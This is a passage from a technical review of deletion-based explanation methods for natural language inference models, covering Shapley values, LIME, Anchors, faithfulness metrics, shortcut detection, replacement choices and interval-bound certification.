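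| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each word gets half the credit. For *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is its average contribution over all *n*! orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, and v(S) is the probability of the predicted label when only the words in *S* are present. The values always add up to the probability of that label for the intact input minus its probability for an empty one.

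Calculating Shapley values exactly takes 2ⁿ runs for a pair with n tokens. Tongloy and colleagues did this for 55 short e-SNLI pairs, the longest of which has 14 tokens and took 16,384 runs. A pair of median length, with 23 tokens, would take more than eight million, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample of orders. On the 55 pairs, deleting the word with the highest Shapley value changed the Born Transformer's answer in 55%, 44% and 38% of cases across three training runs. Deleting the word ranked highest by the model's built-in evidence, a form of integrated gradients, changed the answer in 33%, 29% and 33% of cases.

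With every word switched off, Tongloy and colleagues' conventional NLI transformer predicted neutral with a probability between 0.78 and 0.98, depending on the training run. If the model then predicts neutral for a real pair with a probability of 0.95, the two probabilities may differ little, which leaves little or nothing to divide among the words. Their scores can therefore add up to almost nothing even if the model used the sentences.

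Shapley values also have a limitation. Suppose a different model predicts contradiction only when "old" and "indoors" are both present. The second word restored now gets all the credit, so each word's average is again ½. The values therefore don't distinguish a model that needs both words from a model that needs only one of them.

### LIME and Anchors

LIME also uses many deletions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the original one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For text, LIME deletes random sets of words, records the prediction for each version, and fits a weighted sum:

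f(version) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weights *w* are the explanation. If all four versions of the "old" and "indoors" hypothesis count equally, the best fit gives each word a weight of ½, with *b* = ¼. The fitted sum for the intact hypothesis is then 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. This poor fit is a sign that the words' effects don't simply add up.

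LIME normally counts versions close to the original more heavily. In this example, the less the version without both words counts, the closer the two words' weights come to zero, which is the leave-one-out result. LIME's explanation therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses.

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. In an early description, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), the method looks for the shortest set of conditions that almost always keeps the prediction the same when the rest of the input changes. A rule's *precision* is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that keep the original prediction. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search, requires a precision of at least τ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Among the rules that qualify, the method chooses the one with the greatest *coverage*, which is the share of inputs the rule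 applies to.

When either word alone can produce the contradiction, Anchors can explain it with the rule "the hypothesis contains *indoors*". The rule has to include both words if the model needs both, so Anchors distinguishes two cases that Shapley values don't separate. But it returns only one rule, so a reader shown the rule about "indoors" won't learn that "old" would also have produced the contradiction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, treats Anchors as a borderline case because a rule doesn't give a number for each word.

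Input reduction also ends with a small set of words that preserves the prediction, but it tests them only with all other words deleted, whereas an anchor has to preserve the prediction across many versions of the surrounding text.

| Method | What it measures | Either word is enough | Both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The loss when one word is missing and the rest are present | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
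| Shapley values | A word's average contribution over all orders | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME, all versions equal | A word's weight in the best-fitting sum | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Anchors | The words that are enough to fix the answer | One word | Both words |
| Smallest set that changes the label | The words whose removal overturns the answer | Both words | One word |

The last row shows the result of Li and colleagues' search. In this small example, that result and an anchor together describe the situation completely, and the reader doesn't have to interpret a score for either one.

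### Word pairs across the two sentences

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a list of single-word scores leaves out part of the reason. In the first example, "outside" and "indoors" produce a contradiction because they are incompatible. To test whether a model treats two words as related, a tester can delete each one separately and then both together:

interaction = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

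The result is zero if the effects of the two words add up, positive if the words depend on each other, and negative if one can stand in for the other. For "old" and "indoors" in the model that needs only one of them, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which shows the redundancy that leave-one-out missed.

Suppose that deleting both "outside" and "indoors" lowers the probability of contradiction to 0.03 in the comparing model and 0.08 in the cue model (again, invented figures). The interaction is 0.94 − 0.21 − 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.70 in the comparing model, which connects the two words, and 0.94 − 0.91 − 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.02 in the cue model, which does not.

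Repeated words are another reason to test pairs. Suppose the premise "A black dog is running" entails the hypothesis "A black dog is moving", and a model gives entailment these invented probabilities:

| "Black" deleted from | Correct label | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | Entailment | 0.95 |
| The premise | Neutral | 0.30 |
| The hypothesis | Entailment | 0.96 |
| Both sentences | Entailment | 0.94 |

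Leave-one-out gives "black" a score of 0.65 in the premise and −0.01 in the hypothesis. The word matters in the premise only because the hypothesis also contains it, and the interaction of 0.63 shows this dependence. From the two scores alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the dog's colour matters to the answer but its mention in the hypothesis does not.

Testing every combination of one premise word and one hypothesis word is practical when both sentences are short. A fourteen-word premise and an eight-word hypothesis have 112 such combinations, so the full analysis takes 135 runs, including the single deletions and the intact pair. It still misses dependencies among three or more words, and it misses dependencies between words in the same sentence unless the tester adds those combinations. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues,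 2021) gives an example of a within-sentence dependency from a negative text, in which "not" and "hold" together express the judgment. The removal test examined in the paper nevertheless treated "hold" as less important than "will".

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Different methods often rank the words of the same pair differently, so researchers need a way to compare them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for evaluating explanations, proposed two scores that are themselves deletion tests. If *r* is the set of words that an explanation selects, then:

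- Comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)
- Sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | only r)

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence without the selected words. It should have a low sufficiency score, because the selected words alone should preserve the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a score near zero means that the words are sufficient.

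An explanation can have a perfect score on one measure and a poor score on the other. In the example where either word is enough, selecting only "indoors" gives the ideal sufficiency of 0, but comprehensiveness is also 0 because "old" remains. Selecting both words gives a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

Most methods rank all the words instead of selecting a set, so DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They designed this for texts of very different lengths. It suits NLI less well because in a 23-token pair, 1% is about a quarter of a token and 5% is about one token.

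They tested three methods on e-SNLI, using a classifier that combines BERT with a recurrent network:

| How the method ranks words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| At random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME is clearly best on comprehensiveness. On sufficiency, its lead over random order is only about 0.10, and the attention weights do worse than random. Sufficiency may be hard to achieve in NLI because a few isolated words rarely preserve the relation between two sentences. LIME has an advantage in both tests because it learns its weights from versions of the input with words missing.

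Leave-one-out has an even greater advantage when the test removes a single word, because the method tries every deletion and picks the most damaging one. A fairer test removes several words at once.

Yin and colleagues ran such a test on reviews and news articles, though not on NLI. They compared LIME with occlusion, a close relative of leave-one-out that replaces one word at a time with a reference value. For BERT, LIME's comprehensiveness was slightly higher on two sets of reviews (0.562 against 0.498, and 0.511 against 0.480) and much higher on news (0.461 against 0.233). For a recurrent network on one of the review sets, occlusion's comprehensiveness was much higher than LIME's (0.750 against 0.378). Occlusion was also better than integrated gradients at finding a few influential words, but integrated gradients gradually became better as the lists of words grew longer. This fits the weakness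 with redundant words, since scoring words one at a time can't identify a group of words that matter only together.

Sufficiency is closely related to Anchors. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines a version of it as the probability that other inputs fitting the same explanation get the same prediction, which is exactly an anchor's precision. DeYoung and colleagues' version tests only one altered input, the original with everything outside the explanation removed.

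Most of this evidence comes from older or very small models. Tongloy and colleagues' study is from November 2026, but their models have only about 1.5 million parameters. *ICE* tested larger models on e-SNLI, but only to see whether attention identifies the important words. Little work has tested how well leave-one-out, LIME or Shapley values explain the NLI answers of a current large language model.

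### Agreement with human highlights

Another way to judge an explanation is to compare it with the words that people consider important. The e-SNLI annotators highlighted words under different rules for each label. They had to mark at least one word in the premise for an entailment and at least one in each sentence for a contradiction. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis.

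People mostly agree on what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues compared each of three annotators with the majority, and the average F1 score was about 0.80. Tongloy and colleagues counted a word as highlighted if any of the three annotators had marked it. If a pair had *k* highlighted words, they took the *k* words that a method ranked highest and calculated what share of them people had highlighted. These are the results for 1,000 pairs, with the conventional transformer for the methods that need a model:

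| Ranking | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Last token of the pair first | 0.59 |
| Rarest content word in the hypothesis first | 0.58 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.55 |
| Attention | 0.54 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.50 |
| Hypothesis tokens in random order | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 |
| All tokens in random order | 0.35 |

The two rankings that best match the words annotators marked don't use a model. Annotators tend to mark late, rare words in the hypothesis, so a method can score well by preferring those words even if the model didn't rely on them. Leave-one-out matches the annotations no better than shuffling the hypothesis does, but it finds nearly every decisive word. Deleting the last token, by contrast, seldom changes the answer.

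DeYoung and colleagues distinguish between a *plausible* explanation, which people find convincing, and a *faithful* one, which identifies what the model actually relied on. Agreement with annotators measures only plausibility, and in NLI an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. In a neutral pair, every highlighted word is in the hypothesis, so the explanation of a model that never reads the premise could match the highlights perfectly. The explanation and the highlights can also match for different reasons, since a person may mark "sleeping" because it conflicts with the premise, while a model may rely on the word because it usually appears in contradictions.

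If a model predicts neutral because of "is" and "always", a faithful explanation should select those two words, and annotators would probably disagree with it. Choosing explanation methods by their agreement with annotators would favour methods that hide this kind of shortcut.

### From explanations to shortcuts

Haraguchi and colleagues automated the step from explaining a single prediction to identifying a shortcut, which affects many predictions. Their method extracts a pattern from a single pair, checks how widely the model applies it, and then tests whether it leads to mistakes on different data.

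The pattern consists of the words that survive their masking version of input reduction, which ranks words by integrated gradients, together with the model's label. An example is "never → contradiction". They called a pattern a shortcut if it met three conditions:

- **Generality:** RoBERTa predicts the pattern's label for more than 50% of the ANLI pairs containing its words.
- **Accuracy at home:** When RoBERTa predicts that label for MNLI pairs containing the words, it is right more than 70% of the time.
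- **Change on new data:** RoBERTa's F1 score on ANLI pairs containing the words, minus its score on all of ANLI, is below −0.05. This threshold seems to mean a fall of more than five points.

They also discarded patterns whose words appeared in fewer than 100 ANLI pairs.

The out-of-distribution data is necessary because a shortcut gives correct answers on the dataset the model learned it from. On MNLI alone, "never" looks like a reliable sign of contradiction, and the problem appears only on ANLI. Testing on out-of-distribution data also separates harmful patterns from harmless ones without asking people which words should matter. A word can be relevant and still be a shortcut, as when a sentiment model labels every review containing "worst" as negative.

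The method found the familiar negation cues and two patterns that Haraguchi and colleagues describe as previously unknown, "soon → neutral" and "is, always → neutral". These two patterns cover far fewer examples than the negation cues. "Not" appeared in 8,708 of the MNLI pairs and "never" in 1,515, while "soon" appeared in 142 and "is" with "always" in 102.

RoBERTa's F1 score on all of ANLI was 77.8, which is surprisingly high given that an MNLI-trained RoBERTa tested by Arakelyan and colleagues labelled only 46.4% of the pairs in ANLI's first round correctly. Haraguchi and colleagues used ANLI's training pairs, which may be easier than its test pairs. If the public model they downloaded had been trained on some of ANLI, the data would not be truly out-of-distribution, and the method could miss shortcuts.

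Finding a pattern also does not show that it causes the prediction. Contradictions in ANLI contain negation more often than other pairs do, so even a model that correctly uses both sentences would predict contradiction for many pairs with "never". A high generality score includes these correct predictions. Pairs with "not" may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure for validating the shortcuts they find. They also note that if masking never changes the prediction, the method reports the last remaining word, which may not have influenced the prediction.

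Deletion can supply part of the missing check. For each pattern, a tester can collect ANLI pairs in which the model wrongly predicts the pattern's label, rewrite them without the suspected word while keeping the correct label the same, and run the model again. If "soon" is responsible for the wrong neutral predictions, many of them should become correct. Changing a different word in the same pairs gives a baseline, since some wrong answers will change after any edit. Both the check and the method itself work only for patterns made of particular words, so the method can't find the word-overlap shortcut, which has no fixed vocabulary.

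## When deletion-based explanations mislead

Deleting a word may lower the probability of an answer because the word was evidence for it or because the deletion damaged the sentence. A leave-one-out score can't distinguish between these two causes.

### The out-of-distribution objection

A sentence with a word deleted or blanked out is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the sentences in the model's training data. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give an example from film reviews. Their model labelled "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a blank placeholder lowered this to 0.890, although the comma expresses no opinion of the film. They argue that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar input, which makes the importance scores of unimportant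 words too high. Input reduction showed the opposite problem, with models staying confident on meaningless fragments, so removing words can make importance scores either too high or too low.

Broken grammar can also favour one label. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment model that treats any ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" leaves "It's a", and the prediction flips to negative because the text is ungrammatical. Many words in a positive review would therefore seem important, but few in a negative one would. Similarly, if an NLI model predicted neutral whenever a sentence was ungrammatical, most nouns and verbs would get high scores in entailment and contradiction pairs, but almost no words would in neutral pairs.

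Deleting a single word seems to do little damage on average, since filling the gap with a plausible word barely helped Pham and colleagues' BERT. But the damage can still be large for particular words, and it grows with the number of deletions. LIME removes about half of the words at a time, and the same BERT lost 25.7 points of accuracy on e-SNLI pairs altered this way. Some of that loss must come from missing information rather than damage.

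In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider a more basic reply. For a single trained model, deleting the word certainly caused the change in output, because the tester changed nothing else. A model familiar with shortened sentences would have had different training data and so would be a different model. The original model's behaviour on damaged input is therefore a fact about that model.

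Real users also send sentences with words missing, which justifies using such sentences to test robustness but not to explain predictions. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, and that scores from unfamiliar input partly reflect something else. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Each score is then the predicted label's probability given the word minus its probability given only a mask token. The fine-tuning data contains no mask tokens, so the probability given the mask depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

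### Comparing the replacements

| Method | What the model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Outright removal | A shorter sentence | The grammar may break, and later words change position. |
| Attention mask | The original positions, with one word hidden | The tester needs access to the model's internals. |
| Mask token | A marker in place of the word | The marker is missing from the fine-tuning data. |
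| Zero vector | A vector of zeros in place of the word | The vector corresponds to no word. |
| Averaging | Several complete sentences | The substitutes have meanings of their own, and the method is slow. |

Papers use the name "zero" for different things. Kim and colleagues use it for the padding token, which is token number zero in BERT's vocabulary and has its own vector. Hase and colleagues use it for a vector of zeros.

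To compare the five methods, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of SNLI and SST-2, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Because every method removed random tokens from the same texts, they took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the method produces less familiar input. Attention masks and mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, a zero vector lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than a mask token did. Kim and colleagues had left the mask token out of their comparison because it doesn't appear during fine-tuning. However, it is common in BERT's pretraining inputs, which may be why it works well.

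Averaging was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, although it is the only one designed to produce natural sentences. The comparison was not quite fair to averaging. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues took the majority prediction over ten random deletions of each text, which should raise accuracy, but they used only one for averaging because it was so slow. Accuracy is also a poor measure of naturalness here. If a language model replaces "outside" with "inside", the new sentence is natural but supports a different label.

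### Averaging over plausible substitutes

Kim and colleagues call their version of averaging *input marginalization*. They hide word *i*, ask BERT which words could fill the gap, run the classifier with each candidate *w*, and weight the results by how likely BERT considers each candidate:

p(y | x without i) = Σ p(y | x with w in the gap) × p(w | rest of x)

The word's score is the difference between the logarithms of the odds before and after:

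score = log₂ odds(y | x) − log₂ odds(y | x without i), where odds = p / (1 − p)

Consider the premise "A young man is waiting outside" and the hypothesis "The man is waiting indoors", with a model that gives contradiction a probability of 0.94. In this invented example, BERT has four candidates for the place of "outside":

| Candidate | Likelihood | Probability of contradiction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
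| outside | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.470 |
| inside | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| nearby | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The products add up to 0.554, so the score is 3.97 − 0.31 = 3.66. If deleting the word lowers the probability to 0.21, the same formula gives 5.88. The original word is one of the candidates, so the higher the probability BERT assigns it, the lower its score.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, but Kim and colleagues kept only candidate replacements with a likelihood above 0.00001, which left an average of 791 per word. Explaining a 23-token pair would then take about 18,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 24 for leave-one-out. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the ten most likely candidates, which cover about 90% of the probability on e-SNLI.

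Kim and colleagues explained a recurrent network's predictions on SNLI. Over 500 pairs, words in the hypothesis scored about twice as high as words in the premise. They suggest that the model learned to focus on the hypothesis because SNLI repeats each premise with several hypotheses. In one contradictory pair, the premise describes a man with wild hair playing a guitar, and the hypothesis is "the bald man played the drums." The contradiction between "wild hair" and "bald" received higher scores than the one between the instruments.

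This network labelled only 63.1% of the test pairs correctly, less than the 67.0% that Gururangan and colleagues got from a classifier that never saw the premise. Such a model's reliance on the hypothesis is unsurprising, and we can learn little from its scores about how a competent NLI model works. Kim and colleagues also made all their numerical comparisons with other replacements on film reviews.

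Harbecke and Alt had proposed nearly the same method a few months earlier and applied it to a large RoBERTa model that scored 90.2% on MNLI. Their word scores had an average correlation of only 0.60 with those from deleting the word, and 0.58 with those from replacing it with an unknown-word token. The choice of replacement therefore changes the explanation considerably, but these correlations don't show which explanation is better.

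Pham and colleagues tried to find out. They removed words from e-SNLI pairs in order of importance, until 20% were gone, and measured the area under the curve of the model's probability. A lower area means that the ranking found the influential words sooner. They ran the test twice, first deleting the words and then replacing each with BERT's best guess:

| How the ranking method removes a word | Test deletes words | Test replaces words |
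|---|---|---|
| Outright removal | 0.251 | 0.333 |
| Padding token | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Averaging | 0.391 | 0.282 |

Averaging does worst in the first test and best in the second. Each test favours the method that alters sentences the same way the test does. Kim and colleagues had used only the second test. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn more generally in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that overlooked logical errors in such evaluations lead to unfair comparisons.

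This bias can be avoided by removing the top-ranked words from the training data as well, training new models, and measuring how much accuracy they lose. Pham and colleagues did this on film reviews, where the original accuracy was 92.6%. With a tenth of the words removed, new models scored 74.6% when leave-one-out chose the words, 76.2% when averaging did, and 89.2% when they were chosen at random. Leave-one-out's small lead disappeared when more words were removed. Both methods therefore find informative words, but the test measures what new models can learn from the remaining text rather than what the original model used.

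Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the averaging formula. In one e-SNLI contradiction, the premise is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", and in the hypothesis they are preparing cars for racing. When "hot" is hidden, BERT gives it a likelihood of 0.9997, so nearly all the weight goes to the original sentence and the word's score is close to zero. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights three times, and the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" still stayed close to zero. Leaving the original word out of the average wouldn't help, because the remaining candidates are so unlikely that the sentences would be unnatural again.

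Harbecke and Alt interpret their scores as the information a word adds to the rest of the sentence. A score near zero for "hot" is correct in that sense, but misleading as a measure of whether the classifier uses the word. In NLI, many hypothesis words also appear in the premise, so a language model can copy them from there. Averaging may therefore give low scores to the words that make a pair an entailment.

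Natural substitutes are more useful when many words are missing. Pham and colleagues changed LIME so that BERT filled every gap with its top prediction. On film reviews, this slightly but consistently improved results in the retraining tests, though it didn't improve agreement with the words people had highlighted.

### Training on sentences with words missing

Hase and colleagues propose changing the model instead of the replacement. In their *Counterfactual Training*, every training example appears twice with the same label, once intact and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Because the model is trained on sentences with missing words, its output on them depends on what it learned from data.

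With this training, BERT's accuracy on SNLI pairs with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods nearly vanished. The cost on intact inputs was small:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | NLI | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 74.2% | 73.8% |
| FEVER | Checking claims against a text | 89.7% | 89.7% |
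| Evidence Inference | Results of clinical trials | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 69.0% | 67.8% |

Training also changed which explanation methods seemed best. The next table gives sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better) on SNLI, in percentage points of probability. The two search methods use about 1,000 runs to try different selections of words, score each one with the test itself, and keep the best. Random search picks the selections at random, while parallel local search improves several step by step.

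| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Anchors beats LIME on sufficiency for the ordinary models but loses to it after Counterfactual Training. The negative scores mean that random search could find selections of words that made an ordinary model more confident than the intact pair did. Such selections were much harder to find after the training, which suggests that many of them had raised confidence through the model's erratic behaviour on fragments.

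Across the datasets, only parallel local search consistently beat random search. Both search methods have an advantage over LIME because they optimise the score used in the test. A good result for a search method shows that words with a good score exist, but those words don't necessarily explain any better how the model reached its answer on the intact pair.

Keeping the original label is a more serious problem for NLI. A contradiction that has lost 80% of its words often no longer supports any definite label, yet the training rewards the model for still predicting contradiction. The model has to base that prediction on whatever words remain, including cues such as "sleeping". This training does give the scores a clear meaning. The model learns how well each fragment predicts the dataset's label, so a word's score reflects how much that word improves the prediction. But a word that improves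 the prediction only because of an annotation artifact scores just as highly. The method is therefore unsuitable for a tester who wants the model to detect missing evidence. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that the method removes all influence of the random starting weights.

### Scores that shift after a deletion

Even accurate importance scores may apply only to the exact sentence that produced them. In a reading-comprehension example from Feng and colleagues, the question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The least important word was "contest". After they deleted it, "advertisement" became the most important word. After they deleted the new least important word, "advertisement" became the least important. The model's answer stayed the same throughout.

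Feng and colleagues use the term *second-order sensitivity* for a large change in the explanation when the output barely changes. These shifts show that the model does not add up separate contributions from each word, although a list of word scores suggests that it does.

A shift can be correct, however. When either "old" or "indoors" is enough for a contradiction, deleting "old" raises the score of "indoors" from 0 to 1 because the answer now depends on "indoors" alone. Feng and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out is not at fault when it gives a low score to a word that the model needs but relies on too little. In their question about where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" got the lowest score for this reason, and an explanation that highlighted the word would have hidden the model's error.

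### The sensitivity and stability criteria

Yin and colleagues proposed two tests of explanations that do not remove words. The *sensitivity* test keeps every word but adds noise to the vectors of the words that an explanation selects. It measures the smallest amount of noise that changes the prediction:

ε = min ‖δ‖ such that the prediction for e(x) + δ differs from the original

Here e(x) is the matrix of word vectors, and the noise δ may affect only the selected words. A low ε is good because a small change to important words should be enough to change the answer.

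The *stability* test replaces up to four words with synonyms, keeping only versions that change the model's probability by at most 0.1 (for BERT). Among these, it searches for the one whose explanation differs most from the original's. The score is the rank correlation between the two explanations, so 1 means that both rank the words in the same order of importance.

These are the results for BERT on film reviews:

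| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Noise needed (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| Random order | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

LIME scores best of these methods on tests that remove words, but it is the least stable apart from random order. VaPGD, which Yin and colleagues designed, takes many small steps away from the input in the direction that lowers the model's confidence, and scores each word by how far its vector moves. It is the most stable method and needs the least noise on the sensitivity test, but it scores far below LIME on comprehensiveness. Its lead on the sensitivity test has the same weakness as the lead of averaging in Kim and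 colleagues' test, because the sensitivity test finds the noise with the same kind of search that VaPGD uses.

The criteria also serve different purposes, since a removal test shows what supported the answer and a sensitivity test shows where the model is vulnerable. Deleting "hate" from a review that the model considers positive barely lowers its confidence, so the removal test treats the word as unimportant. Replacing "hate" with something more negative might flip the prediction, so the sensitivity test treats it as important.

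Low stability may come from the model rather than the explanation method, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can reach nearly the same probability for different reasons. Some of the synonyms are also poor. In one news item, "general motors" became "comprehensive motors" and "billion" became "trillion". A changed explanation may be appropriate for such a sentence. LIME's random sampling could add to its instability, particularly on Yelp, where reviews average about 120 words and LIME's stability was only 0.002. High stability does not prove that an explanation is good, because a method that always ranked the words from last to first would be perfectly stable.

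Synonyms would cause an extra difficulty in NLI. Changing "running" to "jogging" only in the premise reduces the premise's word overlap with a hypothesis that contains "running", so a model that relies on overlap may have to use different evidence to reach the same answer.

### Checks before trusting an explanation

1. **Random deletions.** Delete the top-ranked word, then delete other words from the same sentence one at a time and compare the falls in probability. Choose words of the same part of speech, since removing a noun usually does more damage to the grammar than removing an adverb. If the other words cause almost as large a fall, the top score mostly reflects the damage. For an explanation with several words, delete the same number of random words together.

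2. **A second replacement method.** Repeat the ranking with a mask token or an attention mask, or with substitutes if the model is available only through a company's interface. Words that rank high both times are the safest to report. If a word scores high under deletion but low under averaging, look at the sentence. When the deletion left it ungrammatical, the deletion score may be too high. When the missing word is easy to guess, the averaged score is probably too low.

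3. **Joint deletion of suspected duplicates.** If two parts of a pair seem to support the same answer, such as "bald" and "the drums" in "the bald man played the drums", delete them together as well as separately. If only the joint deletion changes the answer, the low individual scores are misleading. Kim and colleagues' formula also works for two words at once, by averaging over pairs of substitutes.

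4. **A planted cue.** Add a made-up word to many of the contradictions in the training data and train a copy of the model. To confirm that the copy learned the cue, add the word to entailed and neutral hypotheses and check that the prediction changes to contradiction. A sound method should then rank the made-up word first in those pairs. For a prompted model, the tester can put the rule in the instructions instead. It is also worth planting two interchangeable cues in the same hypothesis, because leave-one-out should miss both, and a method meant to handle duplicates should not. An artificial cue is usually stronger than a natural one, so a method that fails this check is unreliable, but one that passes may still miss weaker cues.

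## Training and certifying models against deletion

Deletion tests and explanations can reveal faults in a model but not correct them. Some researchers have tried to correct such faults through training, and others have tried to prove that they can't occur. These researchers have used the word "robustness" for two opposite goals.

The first goal is protection against tampering. If a spammer removes a few words from a message, the spam filter should still give the same answer. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) state this goal for a classifier *f*, an input *x* and a limit of *r* edits. With deletions as the only edits, it reads:

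f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ made by deleting at most r words from x

The second goal is protection against shortcuts. A model that has lost its evidence should not stay certain. Welbl and colleagues turned a weak form of this goal into a rule. If ŷ is the label that the model predicts for the intact input, then:

p(ŷ | x′) ≤ p(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting any words from x

A model can satisfy both conditions, for example if its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.70 after a deletion and its label stays the same. But training for the first goal pushes the model to keep its answer when words are missing, while training for the second pushes it to lower its confidence in that answer. Neither formula includes the correct label of the shortened input, so neither distinguishes deletions that should change the answer from deletions that shouldn't.

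### Interval bound propagation

The second rule covers every subset of the words, and there are far too many subsets to test one by one. Welbl and colleagues instead used *interval bound propagation*, which calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every possible deletion.

They applied it to the decomposable attention model, which gives each pair of premise and hypothesis words a similarity score. For each hypothesis word, the model converts these scores into attention weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the premise's word vectors. It likewise averages the hypothesis's word vectors for each premise word. A small network then combines each word with its average, the model adds up the results for each sentence, and a second network turns the two sums into a score for each label.

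For one deleted premise word, the calculation has five steps (the numbers are invented):

1. **Rescale the attention weights.** The model scores each combination of words separately, so deleting a word leaves the other scores unchanged. The remaining weights only have to add up to 1 again, so each is divided by 1 minus the deleted word's weight. If "outside", "man" and "waiting" have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting "outside" leaves 0.6 and 0.4. This step is exact.
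2. **Repeat for every position.** A fourteen-word premise gives fourteen exact versions of the averaged vectors.
3. **Take the minimum and maximum.** If one coordinate is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.4 depending on the deleted word, its interval is [0.2, 0.5].
4. **Pass the intervals through the remaining layers.** Suppose a unit computes 2x − 3y + 1, where *x* lies in [0.2, 0.5] and *y* in [0.1, 0.3]. Its lowest possible value uses the smallest *x* and the largest *y*, which gives 0.5. Its highest uses the opposite ends and gives 1.7.
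5. **Compare the probabilities.** The highest possible probability of the predicted label combines that label's highest score with the lowest scores of the other two. If this is no higher than the probability on the intact pair, no single deletion can break the rule.

The intervals are usually too wide. In step 4, the smallest *x* may come from deleting "outside" and the largest *y* from deleting "man", a combination that no single deletion produces. The method can therefore fail to verify a pair that obeys the rule, but it never verifies one that breaks it.

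For a single deletion, running the model on all fourteen shortened premises is easier than computing intervals and gives an exact answer. The intervals become useful when any number of words may be missing. The remaining words' weights always add up to 1, so each coordinate of the averaged premise vector lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the individual word vectors. The sum for the premise is also easy to bound because every word adds a positive amount. If three words add 2, 5 and 3 to one coordinate, the sum after deleting one or two of them must lie between 2 and 8.

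Computing interval bounds takes little more time than running the model normally. For 300 SNLI pairs, it took 3 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for a normal run. Beam search took 505 seconds, and an exhaustive search capped at 200,000 runs per pair took almost 13 hours.

### Training with the bounds

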